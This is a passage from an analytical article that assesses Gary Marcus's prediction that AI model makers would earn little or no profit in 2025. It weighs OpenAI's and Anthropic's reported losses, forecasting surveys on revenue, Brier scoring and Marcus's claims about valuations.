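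Google, Microsoft and Meta are harder to classify, since all three build AI models and made large profits in 2025, but none reported a profit from models. Companies publish results by division, and AI models span several divisions. Alphabet, Google's parent, earns money from its Gemini models through search advertising, subscriptions and cloud computing, but records the cost of developing general-purpose models at group level. Meta gave its Llama models away and used AI to sell more advertising. Microsoft announced in January 2025 that its AI business had reached annualised revenue of $13 billion, but didn't give the costs.

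Better disclosure would only partly solve this. If Gemini improves Google's search results and people click on more advertisements, someone has to decide how much of the extra revenue to credit to the model. Depending on that decision, Gemini could be very profitable or a huge expense that protects an older business.

The three big developers had combined operating losses of about $35 billion, so the industry would have been profitable only if Google, Microsoft and Meta together had a hidden profit of more than that on their models, after training costs. Google's entire cloud division, which sells much more than AI models, made a profit of less than half that in 2025. A hidden profit of $35 billion seems unlikely, but a smaller one at Google alone is quite possible. That smaller profit would count against Marcus only if one profitable model maker were enough to prove him wrong.

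## How did Marcus grade the forecast, and how much credit does it deserve?

Marcus counted the forecast as correct, and it was. But it deserves only a little credit, because OpenAI had already told investors to expect years of losses. Revenue for 2025 was much harder to predict, and Marcus did not forecast it.

### His own grade

Marcus reviewed his list in December 2025. He wrote that few AI companies apart from Nvidia were making a profit, and that nobody had much of a technical moat. By his count, 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions had proved correct.

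He didn't grade the predictions one by one in that post or say which one he got wrong. It was presumably not the one about profits, since he treats that as having come true in his summary. He also says there that five others came true: no artificial general intelligence, no system solving more than four of the tasks in his bet with Brundage, and continued trouble with reliability, hallucinations and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). That leaves eleven that could be the wrong one, on subjects such as regulation, robots, driverless cars and copyright lawsuits.

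A score of 16 out of 17 is about what a forecaster should expect after giving each prediction a 94% chance. Marcus gave no probabilities, so nobody can check whether he was that confident. His predictions also overlap a lot, which makes the score weaker evidence of skill than the same score on unrelated predictions would be. Separate entries covered unreliable models, hallucinations, reasoning mistakes and unreliable agents, and a model that stopped making things up could have made all four wrong.

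His summary also slightly changed the claim about profits. He had predicted that profits from AI models would be small, but in December he wrote that few companies were making any. If one model maker had earned $10 billion and all the others had lost a little, the December statement would have been true and the forecast false. In 2025 both were true, so the change didn't affect the grade.

Marcus also graded the forecast about six months before Zitron published OpenAI's audited figures in June 2026, and even longer before Anthropic's came out. The losses turned out to be so large that grading early made little difference.

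### What he wrote once the accounts were public

Two days after the OpenAI leak, Marcus told Business Insider that Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave could fall with OpenAI if its planned sale of shares to the public went badly (Stan, 2026, *Marcus warns OpenAI IPO could sink AI supply chain*). Oracle and CoreWeave rent out computing power, and investors valued all three partners partly on the expectation that OpenAI would keep buying from them. This complicates his forecast's comparison of AI suppliers to sellers of shovels in a gold rush. The suppliers did well in 2025, but some of their sales depended on AI companies that were losing money and needed investors to keep funding them.

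By August the debate was about Anthropic, whose excellent second-quarter results had leaked. In *Is Anthropic Making Money?*, the economist Brad DeLong quoted parts of a post by Marcus and summarised it. Marcus thought the quarter was an anomaly because it came at the height of "tokenmaxxing", a fad for using AI models as heavily as possible, and before cheap Chinese models had taken customers away. Unusual demand from SpaceX had also raised Anthropic's revenue.

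Marcus also answered the claim that Anthropic made money on everything it sold. He accepted that this might be true counting only the cost of running the models. But he argued that a model, unlike a railway track, is out of date within months, so the company has to keep paying to train new ones and can't leave that cost out. This reply to the idea of profit before training supports reading his 2025 forecast as being about operating profit.

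DeLong also expects that selling access to models will make nobody very rich. But he found Marcus's argument thin, because Marcus accepted Anthropic's revenue figures while heavily discounting the profits, and guessed at training costs instead of calculating them. If use of the models grows fast enough, the margin on each answer can pay for training even when models don't last long. DeLong added that he had once been just as doubtful about Google and Facebook, and had been very wrong.

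Anthropic's accounts partly support both DeLong and Marcus. The company made an operating profit in the second quarter, after paying for training, so what DeLong described can happen. It returned to a loss in the third quarter, which fits Marcus's view that the second was unusual.

Marcus had suspected something like this when Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. In a post that day, *What Anthropic left out of their draft S-1* (Marcus, 2026), he complained that parts of the filing omitted the third quarter. He compared the omission to the Sherlock Holmes clue of the dog that did not bark.

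Two weeks later, in Marcus (2026), *Just say no to Anthropic's IPO*, he wrote that Anthropic had never made a profit, "with the possible exception of one anomalous, heavily subsidized quarter". That is accurate if profit means operating profit, and it is a small concession, since he had doubted the good news in August. His other main point was that revenue had grown by 147% in the second quarter and by "a mere 47%" in the third. This is less convincing, because growth of 47% a quarter would multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year if it lasted.

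### How hard was the forecast?

Anyone following the news in late 2024 could have known that OpenAI expected to lose money in 2025. Ma (2024), in *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales*, summarised company documents that the New York Times had seen. OpenAI expected to lose $5 billion on revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and projected revenue of $11.6 billion for 2025.

The Information reviewed further documents in which OpenAI expected to lose $44 billion between 2023 and 2028 and make its first profit in 2029, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show*. OpenAI thought its annual loss might reach $14 billion by 2026, excluding stock compensation. Anthropic was also planning for heavy spending, since Amodei had predicted training costs of up to $10 billion for 2026.

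Marcus mentioned the 2029 date in the same post as his forecast, so he was predicting, with high confidence, that the largest model maker would not be four years ahead of its own plan.

A correct forecast of something nearly everyone expects is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill. Someone who understands the economics of AI very well and someone who copies OpenAI's projections would both have correctly predicted little or no profit in 2025.

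The Brier score, a common way of grading forecasts, illustrates this. It is the square of the difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If well-informed people gave the profit forecast a 95% chance and Marcus gave it 99%, their score would be 0.0025 and his 0.0001, an improvement of 0.0024. If, on another question, most people said 50%, Marcus said 80%, and the event happened, the scores would be 0.25 and 0.04, an improvement of 0.21, almost 90 times as much. These probabilities are invented, but with any realistic ones Marcus would have very little to gain from the profit forecast.

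The investors who valued OpenAI at more than $150 billion didn't expect it to make a profit in 2025, so Marcus's forecast deserves no extra credit for contradicting them. As Ma's article explains, OpenAI showed potential investors the documents while it was raising the money, so they could see the losses coming. They were betting on 2029, when OpenAI hoped for revenue of $100 billion. Marcus thought the company was in trouble and disagreed with them about that bet, but the results for 2025 can't show who was right.

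Marcus has a better claim to credit for the earlier version of the forecast, because he predicted modest profits in March 2024, about six months before the press reported on OpenAI's projections. Habryka gave that prediction almost no marks, but mainly because he counted Nvidia's profits.

Marcus could also have made the 2025 forecast harder by putting a number on the losses, since "modest or nonexistent" profits would have been equally correct if OpenAI had lost $1 billion. OpenAI itself badly underestimated its losses. Even without pay in shares, it lost about $15 billion in 2025, more than the $14 billion it had thought possible for 2026. Its operating losses for 2024 and 2025 add up to almost $30 billion, about two thirds of the $44 billion it had expected to lose over six years. The comparison is rough, because the $44 billion may leave out pay in shares. A forecaster who had said at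 the start of 2025 that OpenAI would lose $20 billion that year would have foreseen something OpenAI's own planners missed.

### Revenue was much harder to predict

Most people who forecast the model makers' revenue for 2025 guessed far too low. The website AI Digest ran a forecasting survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Marcus published his list while the survey was open, and he recommended its questions to his readers. In one question, respondents forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025.

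Epoch AI reviewed the results of the survey, which had 421 respondents. The 317 who answered the question about revenue gave a median forecast of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Only 58% of the 111 valid ranges contained it, the lowest share for any of the seven questions with ranges.

The forecasters underestimated revenue by nearly half, even though Epoch AI thought they were probably more optimistic about rapid AI progress than almost anyone else in the world. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

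Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The true figure for the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low. Some may have thought the question was about revenue for the whole year, but Epoch AI doubted that this explained much. The main reason for the error was that respondents didn't expect revenue to grow almost fivefold.

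A later group did only slightly better. In Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2025), users of the forecasting site answered the same question between 9 and 17 February 2025. The median was $18.2 billion, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from $13.8 billion to $26.2 billion. The actual total was well above that range too, but only nine people took part, so this is weak evidence of what forecasters in general believed.

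OpenAI's projections predicted revenue better than either group did. Its annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024. If that had grown in a straight line and OpenAI had brought in the projected $11.6 billion over 2025, its annualised revenue would have reached almost $18 billion by the end of the year. That is more than the typical survey respondent expected for all three companies combined. OpenAI's actual revenue for 2025 beat the projection by 13%.

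The same leaked documents were therefore a good guide to both profit and revenue. The profit forecast they supported was also the safe one. But most forecasters in the survey predicted revenue well below OpenAI's figures, so anyone who had trusted those figures would have stood out and been much more accurate.

Marcus gave no figure for revenue in his list. He did predict, with medium confidence, that companies would keep experimenting with AI but adopt it only tentatively for serious work. That prediction and his doubts about demand in 2023 suggest that he would have guessed revenue too low. This would have been an understandable mistake, since many AI enthusiasts also guessed low, and a revenue forecast would have tested his views about the AI business much better than his profit forecast did.

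### The forecast about valuations

Marcus did make one prediction in his list that set him against investors. He suggested with medium confidence that the big AI companies might well begin to lose value in 2025, and added the saying that markets can stay irrational for a long time.

Valuations rose steeply instead. OpenAI was worth a little over $150 billion in late 2024. It announced a funding round at $300 billion in March 2025, and in October its employees sold shares at a price that implied a valuation of $500 billion. Anthropic's valuation tripled in six months, from $61.5 billion in a round announced in March to $183 billion in one announced in September.

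Marcus worded this forecast cautiously, so it is a mild failure. It didn't affect his score of 16 out of 17, which covers only his high-confidence predictions. But it repeated the mistake he had just admitted in the same post, where he called himself "flat out wrong about investors".

In December 2025 he updated the prediction, saying he expected people to remember 2025 as the year of the "peak bubble" and the moment when Wall Street began to lose confidence in generative AI. He dated the turn to early September, when Oracle's shares had soared on its AI contracts. He also acknowledged that valuations might rise before they fell. That makes this version very hard to refute, because rising prices can't count against it until someone decides that the fall is overdue.

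Valuations have kept rising since 2025, so if there was a bubble, it did not peak that year. OpenAI's latest valuation was $852 billion by June 2026, according to Garfinkle (2026). In November, Anthropic set a price range for its shares that valued it at up to $1.4 trillion, more than seven times its September 2025 valuation.

Marcus still thinks investors are wrong. In 2023 he suggested that OpenAI might one day look like WeWork, the office-rental company whose valuation collapsed in 2019 when it tried to sell shares to the public. He returned to the comparison in October 2026, in *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?* (Marcus, 2026). He cited price wars, legal liability and a copyright ruling against AI companies as reasons to doubt the valuations that OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking.
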